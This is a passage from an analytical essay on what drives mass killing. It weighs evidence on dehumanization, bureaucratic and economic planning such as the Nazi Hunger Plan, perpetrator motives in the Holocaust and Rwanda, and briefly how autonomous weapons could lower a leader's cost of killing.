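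In the experiment with the sleeping stranger, people who imagined punishing him saw more of a mind in him than people who did not. Rai and colleagues conclude that people who punish for moral reasons want a victim who can understand what is happening to him, and may even attribute human qualities to him that he seems to lack.

The thumb experiment is the only one of the five that varied dehumanization and measured willingness to do harm, so the causal claim depends heavily on it. Its result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Dehumanizing the man made people significantly more willing to hurt him for money and had no detectable effect when the motive was punishment, but the difference between those two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Imagining breaking someone's thumb for $2 million is also very different from shooting a family. The drone experiment had only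 about fifty people in each group, so it could have missed a modest link between dehumanization and support for killing terrorists.

The thumb experiment also used a very mild form of dehumanization. The humanized version described the man as John, aged 29, ambitious and imaginative but high-strung and insecure, while the dehumanized version called him just "a man". Nobody compared him to an animal, so the experiment may instead show that people find it easier to hurt someone anonymous.

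Other research found that outrage and dehumanization go together. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) reports that people who felt more anger and disgust at an offender also dehumanized him more, with correlations of around 0.3 in each of three studies. The findings may conflict because the studies measured dehumanization differently. Rai and colleagues say that earlier work counted calling people cold, superficial or unrefined as dehumanization. A juror could easily think a murderer is cold and unrefined while being certain that he planned the crime and can suffer for it.

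### Why indifference matters most to a calculating killer

If Rai and colleagues are right, dehumanization mainly makes killing easier for people who feel no hostility toward their victims. Someone who thinks the victims deserve to die does not need to stop caring about them first. Someone who kills to achieve something else, such as security, may feel sympathy for the victims that makes killing them harder.

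In the earlier example, indifference to the victims' deaths lowered the threshold at which a leader would prefer killing from a 60% chance of attack to 12%. Indifference cannot lower it much further, because killing would still take troops and money and the victims would still resist, so an indifferent leader who sees no danger leaves the group alone.

Indifference to the victims makes a leader quicker to kill when he fears an attack. A leader who believes the victims are guilty and wants to punish them may kill even without that fear, because he gains something from the killing itself. Suppose he values the punishment at 16 units. His net loss from killing then falls from 20 units to 4, which is less than the 5 he would lose under the alternative, so he prefers killing even if he is certain that no attack will come.

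This helps to explain why coercive killing could stop when its purpose was gone. It also means the strategic account must assume that leaders give the victims' deaths little enough weight for killing to look worthwhile. But a leader can do that without thinking of the victims as vermin. Distance and anonymity can also reduce the weight he gives their deaths, and a planner reading a list of "designated ground zeros" learns even less about the people living there than the participants learned about John from the words "a man".

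### Mental-state words in Nazi propaganda

Laboratory studies cannot show what happened before a real genocide. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) examined whether Nazi propaganda denied that Jews had mental capacities, using English translations of posters, pamphlets, newspapers and speeches. The passages about Jews came to 57,011 words from 140 pieces published between November 1927 and April 1945. The researchers counted the words for mental states in these passages, using a dictionary of 326 terms. Words such as "plan" and "think" indicated agency, and words such as "hurt" and "enjoy" indicated experience.

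Landry and colleagues date the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces went from limited shootings to the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians in Belarus and Lithuania. Before then, experience words became rarer in passages about Jews, by an estimated six or seven words per thousand over nearly fourteen years. The decline was small but statistically significant. Agency words showed no clear trend. Both kinds of word became more common in passages on other subjects from the same pieces, so the decline was not part of a general change in style. The dehumanization hypothesis predicts such a decline, since people tend to care less about those whose feelings they ignore.

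After July 1941, the frequency of agency words in Nazi propaganda passages about Jews jumped by almost five per thousand words. Words for planning and malice, such as "plans", "evil" and "sadistic", became more common, while "love" and "honor" became less common. Landry and colleagues call this demonization, meaning that propagandists portrayed Jews as clever, purposeful and morally subhuman. Landry and colleagues suggest that this portrayal may have reassured executioners who felt revulsion at shooting civilians.

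But agency words jumped by nearly the same amount in the passages that were not about Jews, so the jump probably reflects a change in wartime propaganda as a whole. The two sets of passages differed more afterwards, when agency words seem to have kept increasing in the passages about Jews but declined in the others. Words for threat were also more common in the antisemitic passages after July 1941 than before, which fits a security explanation at least as well as a dehumanization one.

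Only 58 of the study's 210 months had enough text to analyze, and more than 80% of the months before July 1941 were missing. One person chose all the passages. Counting words also cannot distinguish a claim that Jews feel no pain from a claim that they enjoy causing it, because "pain" would count as an experience word in both. The study did not include a hateful regime that did not go on to commit genocide, so it cannot show whether a decline like this one is a warning sign.

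### Cause or excuse

The sociologist Aliza Luft, who studies Rwanda, argues that dehumanization may follow violence instead of leading to it. According to *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, she holds that dehumanizing language can strengthen the norms around killing already under way, justify the killers' actions, and relieve their guilt and trauma. In a 2015 article, Luft showed that people in Rwanda moved between killing, refusing to kill and saving Tutsi during the same few months. A man who killed one Tutsi and hid another was not simply acting on a belief that all Tutsi were vermin, although he may have made an exception for a friend.

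Experiments suggest that harm can change how people see a victim. In 2006 Emanuele Castano and Roger Giner-Sorolla found that people attributed fewer uniquely human emotions to another group after learning that their own group had killed its members. In Rai and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for money saw less humanity in the stranger. Rai and colleagues' experiments therefore suggest that dehumanizing people makes it easier to harm them for gain, and that considering such harm also leads people to dehumanize the victim.

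Dehumanizing speech cannot be only an excuse after the fact, because in both Germany and Rwanda it began before the genocide. But the experiments in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* suggest that calling people animals increases harm by making them seem socially undesirable rather than less human. Similarly, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* links punishment to the belief that someone has a bad character. If Over is right about the mechanism, propaganda that calls a group traitors could be as dangerous as propaganda that calls them lice.

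Nobody has yet separated these effects for Rwanda. The estimate that one radio station caused about 10% of participation covers everything it broadcast, including warnings about the RPF. Over proposes that researchers use a method fixed in advance to count animal comparisons and insults that apply only to humans in Rwandan broadcasts from before and during the genocide. If Luft is right, animal comparisons should have become more common after the killing started.

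Rai and colleagues suggest that when Nazis compared Jews to rats, the main effect was perhaps to reduce the German public's sympathy for Jews rather than to fuel Nazi officials' hatred. Dehumanizing speech could then help a genocide succeed even if the killers never believed it, because fewer of the victims' neighbors would object or offer to hide them.

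## Bureaucratic killing and cruelty beyond strategic need

Many of the officials who helped carry out the Holocaust scheduled trains, registered property and answered letters without ever meeting a victim, so it mattered little whether they thought of Jews as vermin. If such officials could run an extermination without hating anyone, hatred is less necessary to mass killing than it seems. But the men who did the killing often inflicted far more suffering than killing required, which is hard to explain by strategic calculation.

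### Killing as office work

In *Modernity and the Holocaust*, the sociologist Bauman (1989) argues that the Holocaust could not have happened without modern bureaucracy, though he does not think bureaucracy must lead to anything like it. A large organization divides a task into small parts, and a clerk who sees only his own part can easily avoid thinking about the whole. His superiors judge him on efficiency and obedience and take responsibility for the purpose, so a conscientious clerk may feel he has behaved well. Distance also makes it easier to take part, because people feel less pity for victims they cannot see.

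Bauman also claims that the decision to exterminate the Jews grew out of bureaucratic routine. Hitler wanted Germany rid of Jews but did not say how. Officials first promoted emigration, then planned a reservation around Nisko in Poland, and then spent a year planning to ship Europe's Jews to Madagascar. But the German administrators of Poland didn't want more Jews to police, and the British navy controlled the route to Madagascar. Meanwhile, each conquest brought more Jews under German rule. In this account, officials turned to killing as the next workable way to do what they had been told to do, which is close to Valentino's idea of mass killing as a last resort.

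Some of the excess also came from routine. In 1942, when trains were already taking Jews to their deaths, officials issued decrees that forbade German Jews to keep pets or have their hair cut by "Aryan" barbers. Bauman quotes the historian Christopher Browning's explanation that the ministries employed specialists in Jewish affairs who kept producing measures without orders from above. Officials can therefore issue pointless rules as part of their routine work, as well as out of hatred for the victims.

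Bauman relied heavily on Raul Hilberg, whose history *The Destruction of the European Jews* first appeared in 1961. Hilberg divided the destruction into administrative stages. Officials defined who was a Jew, took the Jews' jobs and property, concentrated them in ghettos, and finally killed them. At each stage, officials used the files from the one before. Most of the work looked ordinary, and Hilberg wrote that bureaucrats "could destroy a whole people by sitting at their desk". The German railways billed the SS for the deportations at the third-class passenger rate, with half fare for children under ten and a discount for large groups.

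Hilberg's first stage is evidence against explaining the killing by bureaucracy alone. Before the offices could process Jews, somebody had to decide that Jews were the problem, and that decision came from Nazi ideology. Bauman accepts that Hitler set the goal, and he says that the Nazis first had to remove Jews from the people to whom Germans owed any moral duty. His theory explains how a state can get ordinary people to help with an extermination, but not why it chooses particular victims.

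The best-known portrait of such an official is Hannah Arendt's account of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organized the deportation of Jews from much of Europe. Israel tried him in 1961 and hanged him the next year. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt (1963) wrote that apart from wanting to advance his career "he had no motives at all". She considered him thoughtless rather than stupid or wicked, a man who never realized what he was doing, and called this the banality of evil.

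Arendt also described how the SS dealt with men who had to watch the killing. Its leader, Heinrich Himmler, told them that their task was historic and terribly hard to bear. She thought this turned their pity from the victims to themselves, so that they could dwell on the horror of what they had to see rather than on what they were doing. The SS also tried to weed out men who took physical pleasure in killing.

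### The Hunger Plan

The historians Götz Aly and Susanne Heim made a stronger claim about the role of experts in their 1991 book *Vordenker der Vernichtung* (English title *Architects of Annihilation*). They argued that young economists, demographers and agricultural planners helped bring about mass murder by describing it as a solution to practical problems. Many of these planners thought Poland was poor because it had too many people for its farmland, and that removing the Jews, who ran many small shops and workshops, would make room for a more modern economy.

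Officials also made such calculations about Germans. Those in the program that murdered disabled patients worked out how much food and money Germany would save over ten years by having killed about 70,000 of them. They put the total at more than 800 million marks.

The largest example is what historians call the Hunger Plan, a German plan to starve part of the Soviet Union. Its main author was Herbert Backe, the second-ranking official in the German food ministry. *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* (Arnold and Lübbers, 2007) reports that Hitler gave Backe a special mission in February 1941 and required him to keep it secret even from his own minister. Backe worked with Hermann Göring's economic office and with General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' economic staff.

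On 2 May 1941, seven weeks before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, senior officials from several ministries met to discuss the plan. The minutes, translated in Harvard Law School's *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941), begin by stating that Germany could continue the war only if Russia fed all German armed forces in the war's third year. They then state that "many millions of people will be starved to death" if Germany takes what it needs. The German phrase, *zig Millionen*, is closer to "tens of millions". The next item is that oil seeds matter more than grain.

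Three weeks later, Backe's staff set out the details in guidelines that prosecutors presented at Nuremberg. The trial transcript, on the French history site PHDN (1945), attributes them to the agricultural group of the German economic staff for the east. The guidelines divided the Soviet Union into a fertile south that produced more food than it consumed and a northern forest zone, including Moscow and Leningrad, that depended on the south's surplus. Germany would take the surplus and cut off the north. As *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a collection on war and civilians, points out, this "surplus" was the food that normally fed the cities and the less fertile regions. Planners later estimated that 30 million people would die.

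The guidelines started from the fact that Russia had exported about 11 million tonnes of grain a year before 1914 but recently only one or two million. They attributed the drop to population growth, from about 140 million to 170 million, most of it in cities. By their figures, a Soviet citizen consumed about 250 kilograms of grain a year, and reducing that to 220 kilograms and feeding horses less would almost restore the old surplus.

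Taking 30 kilograms of grain from each of 170 million people yields 5.1 million tonnes, which is also the entire yearly ration of about 20 million people. In principle, Germany could have obtained the same grain by cutting everyone's ration by 12% or by giving 20 million people nothing. The planners chose something close to the second option, probably because soldiers can seal off a region more easily than they can ration a whole country. That choice makes sense as a way to save manpower only if the deaths count for almost nothing.

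The Hunger Plan had a security motive of a kind. German leaders blamed hunger during the First World War for the collapse at home in 1918, and they feared it would happen again. But the people they expected to starve were not a threat. They were going to die because they ate food that Germany wanted. In that respect, the plan is probably closer to killing without hostility than anything else the Nazis did.

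Historians disagree about how firm the plan was. Alex Kay compares the May meeting with the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. Arnold and Lübbers think he reads too much into one short set of minutes that don't list who attended. General Thomas had called the meeting to settle organizational questions, and his office generally preferred to keep conquered factories running. According to Arnold and Lübbers, Backe used the meeting to demand something more radical. Kay himself has written that the planners had no clear idea how to carry out the policy.

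Germany never captured Moscow or Leningrad and had too few troops to seal off the forest zone. City people walked to the villages to barter for food, and some German soldiers gave food to starving women and children. The policy was deadliest where the victims could not escape. Hundreds of thousands of people starved in besieged Leningrad, and about two million captured Soviet soldiers had died in German hands by February 1942. The New York Review of Books puts deaths from the German policy of killing by hunger at four million.

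Late in 1941 Hitler ordered that Soviet prisoners be put to work, because the war was lasting longer than he had expected and German industry was short of labor. The order came too late for most of the men captured that year, and prisoners kept dying in huge numbers, but Germany had changed its policy in response to its changing needs.

### Whose lives the planners counted

The planners' calculations assumed that some lives were worth more than others. In another document in the PHDN transcript, German officials ranked who would be fed first: combat troops, then other troops in enemy territory, troops at home, German civilians and, last, the population of the occupied territories. The amount of grain available did not dictate that order. An official who valued a Russian life at even a small fraction of a German one would have cut German rations a little before letting millions of Russians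 starve.

Racial ideology is the obvious source of Backe's proposal, although governments at war commonly feed their own people first. The British government knew in 1915 that its blockade would make German civilians hungry, but it was withholding food from an enemy that could surrender. Backe proposed to take food from people who were already under German rule.

Browning objected to Aly and Heim that economists had given reasons both for killing the Jews and for keeping them alive. In March 1941 the economist Rudolf Gater calculated what it would cost to feed the Warsaw ghetto. His options included undersupplying the ghetto whatever the consequences and giving its people enough work to pay for their food. The local German authorities chose work. But the SS acted on the economic arguments that suited it, and in the summer of 1942 it sent more than a quarter of a million of the ghetto's people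 to the gas chambers at Treblinka, even though its workshops were expanding.

Arendt noticed that the officials' consciences were selective. Wilhelm Kube, who governed occupied Belarus, wrote in December 1941 that he was ready to help "solve the Jewish question", but he protested when Jews from Germany, some of them decorated veterans, arrived in Minsk to be killed. He wrote that people from "our own cultural milieu" were different from the natives. Distance and division of labor cannot explain why Kube cared about only one group, because he was close to both.

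### Eichmann outside the courtroom

Arendt's portrait of Eichmann has not held up well. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, the philosopher Bettina Stangneth studied what he wrote and said among friends in Argentina in the 1950s. Willem Sassen, a former SS man, recorded long discussions with him in 1957 for a planned book. In a passage that Chapman University quotes from Stangneth's book, Eichmann said that if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews on their list, he would be satisfied and would say "good, we have destroyed an enemy". He called himself a conscientious bureaucrat with a fanatical warrior inside. Eichmann's biographer David Cesarani also came to see him as a fanatical antisemite living in a world of fantasy.

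Eichmann's conduct during the war is better evidence than his boasting. According to Jewish Review of Books' *The Banality of Evil*, he defied Himmler's order to stop the Hungarian deportations in the autumn of 1944 and oversaw marches of Jews out of Hungary, in which many died. A man who cared only about his career would hardly have ignored the head of the SS to keep killing Jews when Germany was losing the war.

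The Argentine papers are also unreliable, because Eichmann was showing off to Nazis in Buenos Aires, just as he was playing the harmless clerk to judges in Jerusalem. The version that Sassen sold to *Life* magazine, reprinted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Excerpts from the Sassen Papers* (2013), softens the remark about destroying an enemy by adding that he did not mean wiping the Jews out entirely. The same excerpts suggest that someone can be committed to an extermination and still hate to watch it. Eichmann says that he was shaken by a mass shooting near Minsk, where he saw soldiers kill a small child in its mother's arms. He complained to his superior that such methods would turn the men into sadists.

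Stangneth keeps more of Arendt's idea than many of Arendt's critics do. Interviewed by Beckerman in *Taking the Banality Out of Evil*, she says a murderous machine needs a few engineers as well as cogs. Eichmann was an engineer who pretended to be a cog, and he knew how to use people who did not think about what they were doing. Arendt may have been right about many of the people who worked for him.

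Much of the killing was not bureaucratic. Germans and their helpers shot between 1.5 and 2 million Jews, usually at close range and often within earshot of the victims' neighbors. Whatever their motives, the shooters must have understood what they were doing.

Eichmann's ideological conviction is compatible with a security motive, since he thought he was destroying an enemy. This fits Leader Maynard's account, but it is evidence against the view that a man in his position needed no beliefs about the victims.

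### Useless violence

Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, described seemingly purposeless cruelty in "Useless Violence", a chapter of *The Drowned and the Saved*. The SS packed people into goods wagons for days without water or a latrine, although a few buckets would have cost nothing. In the camp, prisoners stood for hours at roll call and had to make their straw beds perfectly flat. Levi's own train carried two dying women in their nineties whom the SS had taken from a camp infirmary in Italy, and he asked whether letting them die in bed would have been more economical.

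The best answer Levi could give to his own question came from Franz Stangl, who commanded Treblinka. When the journalist Gitta Sereny asked Stangl why the guards humiliated people they were about to kill, he said it was to condition the men who had to do the work. Filthy and terrified people looked less like human beings, so the guards found it easier to kill them. Levi thought this was the only use that useless violence had. If Stangl was telling the truth, some of the cruelty helped the guards carry out the killing.

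Calculation seems to explain the death marches even less well. In the last months of the war, the SS emptied its camps as the Allies approached and drove the prisoners from place to place. Of more than 700,000 prisoners alive in January 1945, perhaps 250,000 died before the war ended. Goldhagen, who saw these marches as strong support for his thesis about German antisemitism, studied one that left the Helmbrechts camp in Bavaria in April 1945 with about 580 Jewish women. According to him, a courier brought the guards an order from Himmler on the second day not to kill the prisoners. The guards kept beating and starving the Jewish women, and shot women who could not keep up, but they left most of the non-Jewish prisoners behind at another camp.

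The historian Daniel Blatman points out that on other marches many of the dead were not Jewish, and that local policemen, militiamen and teenagers joined in the killing. At Gardelegen, on 13 April 1945, a day before American troops arrived, they and the guards burned or shot about a thousand prisoners in a barn, most of them non-Jews. Local people had heard stories that escaped prisoners were robbing and raping, and they killed these helpless men partly out of fear.

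Killers sometimes seek an audience. Lee Ann Fujii's *Show Time* compares public violence in Rwanda, Bosnia and Maryland, where a mob lynched George Armwood in 1933. Fujii argues that people put violence on display to make a political order real, by acting out who holds power and who belongs. These displays need participants, who join in for different reasons, such as excitement, fear of standing out or loyalty to friends. An observer who saw only the mutilated body would probably misjudge why many of them were there.

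Cruelty can therefore arise for reasons that have little to do with why leaders ordered a killing. It can frighten survivors into obedience or bind the perpetrators together, as when militia leaders in Rwanda made reluctant men strike a blow so that everyone shared the guilt. It can also come from guards who are drunk or bored, or who enjoy their power. Even a campaign begun for purely strategic reasons would include some men like that.

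A leader can want an extermination and still disapprove of cruelty, so an absence of cruelty is not reliable evidence that hatred was absent. In May 1943 an SS court in Munich tried Max Täubner, an officer who had murdered hundreds of Jews in Ukraine without orders. The judges did not punish him for the killings themselves, because they held that the Jews had to be exterminated. They sentenced him to ten years in prison for offenses that included cruelty and taking photographs, but Himmler later pardoned him.

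Cruelty is weak evidence that leaders ordered a mass killing out of hatred, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that torture accompanies 90% of mass killings ordered out of hatred and 75% of those ordered for strategic reasons. Someone who starts out thinking the two motives equally likely and learns that the killers tortured people should raise the probability of hatred only from 50% to 55%. Now suppose that leaders hunt down people who could never have harmed them in 90% of the hateful cases and 15% of the strategic ones. Learning that they did so should raise the probability from 50% to 86%. The choice of victims is stronger evidence of leaders' motives because leaders usually control it, whereas they often do not control how guards treat the victims.

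### Predictions of a purely strategic account

If leaders kill only to remove a danger or gain something they need, we would expect them to use whatever effective method takes the fewest resources and to spare harmless people, especially useful ones. We would also expect them to stop, or at least slow down, when the danger has passed or the resources are needed elsewhere. The starvation of Soviet citizens fits these predictions better than the extermination of the Jews does.

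| Prediction | Starvation of Soviet citizens and prisoners | Extermination of the Jews |
|---|---|---|
| The killers use the cheapest method that works | Mostly yes: officials took food and withheld rations | Partly: the SS looked for cheaper ways to kill, but killing everyone was itself expensive |
| They spare harmless and useful people | No for the harmless; more often for workers from late 1941 | No for the harmless; workers usually gained only time |
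| They stop when the need ends | Partly: the policy changed when Germany needed labor | Rarely: deportations continued while Germany was losing |

Killing Jews hurt the German war effort mainly by depriving it of labor. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states and Belarus, asked his ministry in Berlin whether he should kill all Jews regardless of the army's need for skilled workers. The ministry replied in December that economic considerations should play no part in the decision. By 1944 Germany was using more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners, many of them brought in by force, after killing millions of Jews who could have worked.

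Deporting Jews to the camps disrupted the German war effort less than people often suppose. Arendt wrote that the extermination had so little to do with the war that it "conflicted with and hindered the war's conduct", but the deportations from Hungary to Auschwitz took about 147 trains over eight weeks, or fewer than three a day, when German railways were running thousands. Military traffic also had priority, and in the summer of 1942 the army's needs interrupted the deportations in Poland. The SS does not seem to have risked losing the war in order to kill Jews, but it kept using scarce resources to kill people whose deaths gained it nothing.

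Strategic need could explain only part of the deportation of Jews from Hungary. Germany wanted Jewish workers to build underground aircraft factories, and the SS selected perhaps a quarter of those who reached Auschwitz for labor. But the need for workers does not explain the deportation of babies and grandparents.

The deportation from Rhodes is harder still to explain by security motives. In late July 1944 the Germans sent about 1,700 Jews from Rhodes and neighboring Kos by boat to the Greek mainland and then by train to Auschwitz, a journey of more than three weeks. The Red Army had just captured the Majdanek camp in Poland, and the British controlled much of the sea around Greece. The Germans left the far more numerous Greeks on the islands, even though they might have feared that islanders would help a British landing.

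Sometimes the killers did have a security reason that an outsider would recognize. In November 1943 the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jews in two days at labor camps in the Lublin district, although many were making goods for the German army. Jewish prisoners had recently revolted in Warsaw, Treblinka and Sobibor, and Himmler feared more revolts. The prisoners had become dangerous because they knew the Germans meant to kill them all.

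Explaining the deportation from Rhodes by the danger Nazi leaders perceived means relying on ideology, which a purely strategic account is meant to exclude. A defender of the strategic account can argue that these leaders thought the danger never ended. If they believed that Jews were directing the Allied war effort, a worsening war gave them more reason to kill. But that danger was the imaginary one that Stanton described.

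Himmler gave a security reason for killing Jewish children. In October 1943 he told Nazi party leaders in Posen that he had not felt entitled to exterminate the men and let their children grow up to avenge them. A boy whose father has been murdered might well want revenge one day, and on its face Himmler's reasoning contains no hatred.

The regime did not apply this reasoning to everyone. After German officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, the Gestapo took dozens of the conspirators' children to a home at Bad Sachsa, gave them new surnames and let them live. The regime had executed many of their fathers, so they had as much reason to want revenge as any Jewish child. In 1942, after Czech agents killed a senior SS leader, the SS destroyed the Czech village of Lidice, gassed more than 80 of its children and gave a few who looked German enough to German families. Fear of future avengers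 cannot explain these differences, because the SS decided which children were dangerous largely by whether it thought they could belong to the German nation.

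## The need for human killers, and what automation removes

Himmler could decide that Jewish children had to die, but he needed other men to kill them. A leader with a purely strategic motive also depends on followers, and they may not share his fears. How much this restrains him depends on how many people he needs to carry out the killing and how readily they will take part.

### How many people killed in Rwanda

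In *The Banality of "Ethnic War"*, Mueller (2000) doubts, as Valentino does, that mass killing needs wide public participation. He thinks politicians in Yugoslavia and Rwanda relied on small bands of thugs. The Yugoslav army largely fell apart early in the war. Only half of Serbia's reservists reported for duty, and in Belgrade only 15% did, so Serbian leaders recruited street gangs, soccer hooligans and convicts.

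Mueller suggests that about 50,000 hard-core killers would have been enough for the Rwandan genocide. If each had killed one person a week, they would have killed more than 700,000 people in a hundred days. He considers 200,000 participants possible but "rather high".

Mueller calculated how few people could have carried out the genocide. *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (Straus, 2004) estimates how many did, using interviews with 210 prisoners who had confessed and been sentenced. On average, these prisoners had attacked in groups of 22 people from a single *cellule*, Rwanda's smallest administrative unit. Because the groups' membership changed, Straus assumed 30 to 35 attackers per cellule over the whole genocide. He multiplied this by the roughly 5,850 cellules where genocide took place and added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen. After lowering the figure for areas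 with few Tutsi or an early RPF victory, he estimated 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14 to 17% of active adult Hutu men.

The increase from 22 to 30 or more was partly guesswork, but court records later gave a similar total. In *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023) matched records from about 1.6 million trials in Rwanda's *gacaca* community courts and estimated that the courts found 229,000 to 234,000 people guilty of violent offenses. Other researchers, using less precise court data, have put the number above 400,000.

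Mueller and Straus disagree less than their totals suggest. Straus counts everyone who joined a group that killed or seriously injured civilians, and the prisoners he interviewed admitted to killing an average of 0.7 people each. In his illustration, 180,000 people killing at that rate would account for a quarter of 500,000 deaths, and the other 20,000 perpetrators, mostly soldiers, militiamen and zealots, would have killed about 19 people each. The prisoners had reasons to understate their crimes, but differences in weapons alone would have led some perpetrators to kill far more people than others. Human Rights Watch notes that a soldier with a machine gun might have killed hundreds of people, while a whole group with clubs might have killed one.

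A minority could therefore have done most of the killing, but they needed help. Local people manned roadblocks, searched fields and marshes, and told the militias who was Tutsi. A supply of thugs also doesn't explain why they killed Tutsi in particular, an objection the anthropologist Anna Simons raises in Simons and Mueller's *Book Review of Correspondence* (2001). Mueller replies that thugs could organize themselves around any identity, even loyalty to a soccer team, but this in effect answers a different question. Somebody still has to choose the identity, and in Rwanda the regime's leaders did.

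### The offer at Józefów

Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, most of them from Hamburg. Their average age was 39, most came from the working class, and about a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the Nazi Party. On 13 July 1942 they arrived in the Polish village of Józefów with orders to send the young Jewish men to a labor camp and shoot the other 1,500 or so Jews. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning 1991) reconstructs what happened from postwar interrogations of 210 former members.

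Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was in tears when he explained the orders. He reminded the men that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany, and two witnesses recalled him saying that the village's Jews had supported partisans. Then he told the older men that anyone who did not feel up to the task could step out. One man did, and a captain began to berate him. After Trapp silenced the captain, another ten or twelve men stepped forward. A lieutenant had refused the day before, and his superiors had given him a different job.

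More men dropped out during the day. Some asked their sergeants to release them, and others hid among the trucks or deliberately missed. One stopped after his second victim turned out to be a German Jew, a mother from Kassel who was there with her daughter. Another fired past his victim on his fourth round, ran into the forest and vomited. The men passed around vodka, and most kept shooting until the end.

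*Ordinary Men* (Browning 2024), first published in 1992, estimates that perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, never became killers. By late 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced at least 45,000 onto trains to Treblinka.

Fear of punishment does not explain why most of the men complied. Trapp had offered them a way out, and Browning notes that no defendant in hundreds of postwar trials could document a case of dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Browning puts more weight on careerism and peer pressure. A man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and risked looking like a coward. Two who refused said they did not need to worry about promotion in the police because they had civilian careers waiting for them.

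The men's statements about their motives are weak evidence, because they were talking to prosecutors. Under West German law, admitting to racial hatred could make a killing murder rather than manslaughter. Goldhagen used many of the same records and concluded that the men killed because they were antisemites. Their distress doesn't refute him, since committed Nazis such as Eichmann also found shootings hard to watch. But Goldhagen's explanation does not easily account for the pressure Browning describes, or for men who killed only when someone was watching.

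Browning gives beliefs some role, arguing that war and racial stereotypes made the victims seem distant even at point-blank range. The man who stopped when he met a woman from Kassel had apparently relied on that distance. The battalion is good evidence that most killers need not be zealots, but nobody knows whether the same men would have shot 1,500 Hamburg dockworkers and their families if given the same order.

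### How the strain on shooters contributed to the use of gas

After Józefów, the battalion's commanders changed how it worked. In most later operations, the policemen surrounded the ghettos and drove people toward the trains, while auxiliaries the SS had recruited from prisoner-of-war camps did the most brutal work. The policemen then felt much less responsible, although the trains took their victims to gas chambers.

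SS leaders had worried about the shooters since the previous summer. In August 1941 Himmler watched a mass shooting near Minsk. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, an SS general who was present, later claimed he had told Himmler that the shooters were "finished for the rest of their lives". Himmler asked another commander, Arthur Nebe, to look for a different method. Nebe's men tried explosives and then engine exhaust on psychiatric patients. Later that year the SS began using vans that piped exhaust fumes into a sealed compartment. Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, wrote after the war that gas had come as a relief to him because he had dreaded shooting women and children.

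Both Bach-Zelewski and Höss had reasons to present SS men as suffering. The strain on shooters was also not the only reason for using gas. Nazi doctors had been gassing disabled patients since early 1940, before the mass shootings in the Soviet Union began, and gas made the killing easier to hide and required fewer men. Nor did gas remove the strain completely. In May 1942 August Becker, who inspected the gas vans, warned that unloading the bodies was harming the men who did it. In the death camps, the SS forced Jewish prisoners to do that work.

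Gas greatly reduced the number of killers needed. At Treblinka, about 30 Germans and Austrians and roughly 100 guards killed some 800,000 people, about 6,000 per staff member. At Józefów, the battalion killed about three people per policeman. But the camps still needed many people elsewhere to clear the ghettos and run the trains.

### Whether soldiers are reluctant to kill

Leader Maynard writes that soldiers often struggle to fire at the enemy even when their own lives are in danger. He cites Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, whose 1995 book *On Killing* argues that people have a strong inborn resistance to killing one another.

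Grossman relied heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall claimed that no more than 15 to 25% of American riflemen fired at the enemy in a typical Second World War battle. He said the figure came from interviews with hundreds of infantry companies. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported finding no sign of such statistics in Marshall's surviving notebooks. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to many interviews could not remember him asking who had fired.

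The historian Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had completed during the same war. If anything, the officers complained that their men fired too much. Grossman also claims that better training raised the firing rate to about 55% in Korea and over 90% in Vietnam, but the Korean figure came from Marshall too. Even a soldier who did hold his fire may have been hiding or seen nobody to shoot at.

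Battalion 101 is better evidence about reluctance to kill and how little it may do to prevent killing. Many of the men were horrified on the first day, but Browning found that killing became easier with practice. He therefore treats their brutalization as an effect of the killing rather than its cause.

### Ideology's two jobs

An ideology can motivate leaders to order a mass killing and other people to carry it out, but it may be needed for only one of these. A ruler with a strategic motive might spread hatred that he does not share, or a fanatical ruler might rely on men who want loot and promotion.

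Scholars disagree about how hard the second job is. Leader Maynard quotes the psychologist James Waller's claim that groups wanting to commit mass murder "are never hindered by a lack of willing executioners". Leader Maynard considers this somewhat misleading, because security forces sometimes refuse to attack civilians or turn against their rulers, as in Iran in 1979 and Egypt in 2011. Serbia's leaders found other killers when reservists stayed away, but had to change their military plans to do so.

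Weapons that find and kill people without a human operator would remove the need to persuade people to do the killing. Leaders would still have to judge who is a threat, so ideology could matter as much as before in the decision to kill.

Such weapons could nevertheless affect that decision by lowering c_k, the cost of killing in the earlier inequality, which includes recruiting killers and the risk that they will refuse or rebel. If machines cut c_k from 20 units to 10, the leader would prefer killing when he put the chance of attack above 20%, instead of 60%. Machines might also lower the cost of peaceful alternatives, for example by guarding a border. If the cost of the best alternative then fell from 5 units to 2, the threshold would rise from 20% to 32%.

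Automation would also reduce what a leader loses by extermination. In the earlier example, a calculating leader would not kill everyone other than the men of fighting age, since he would lose 8 units by doing so and save at most 5. If machines reduced the loss to 4, he would kill them whenever he put the chance of attack above 80%. But machines cannot reduce whatever part of the loss comes from his own unwillingness to kill these people.

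### The fear of cheap massacres

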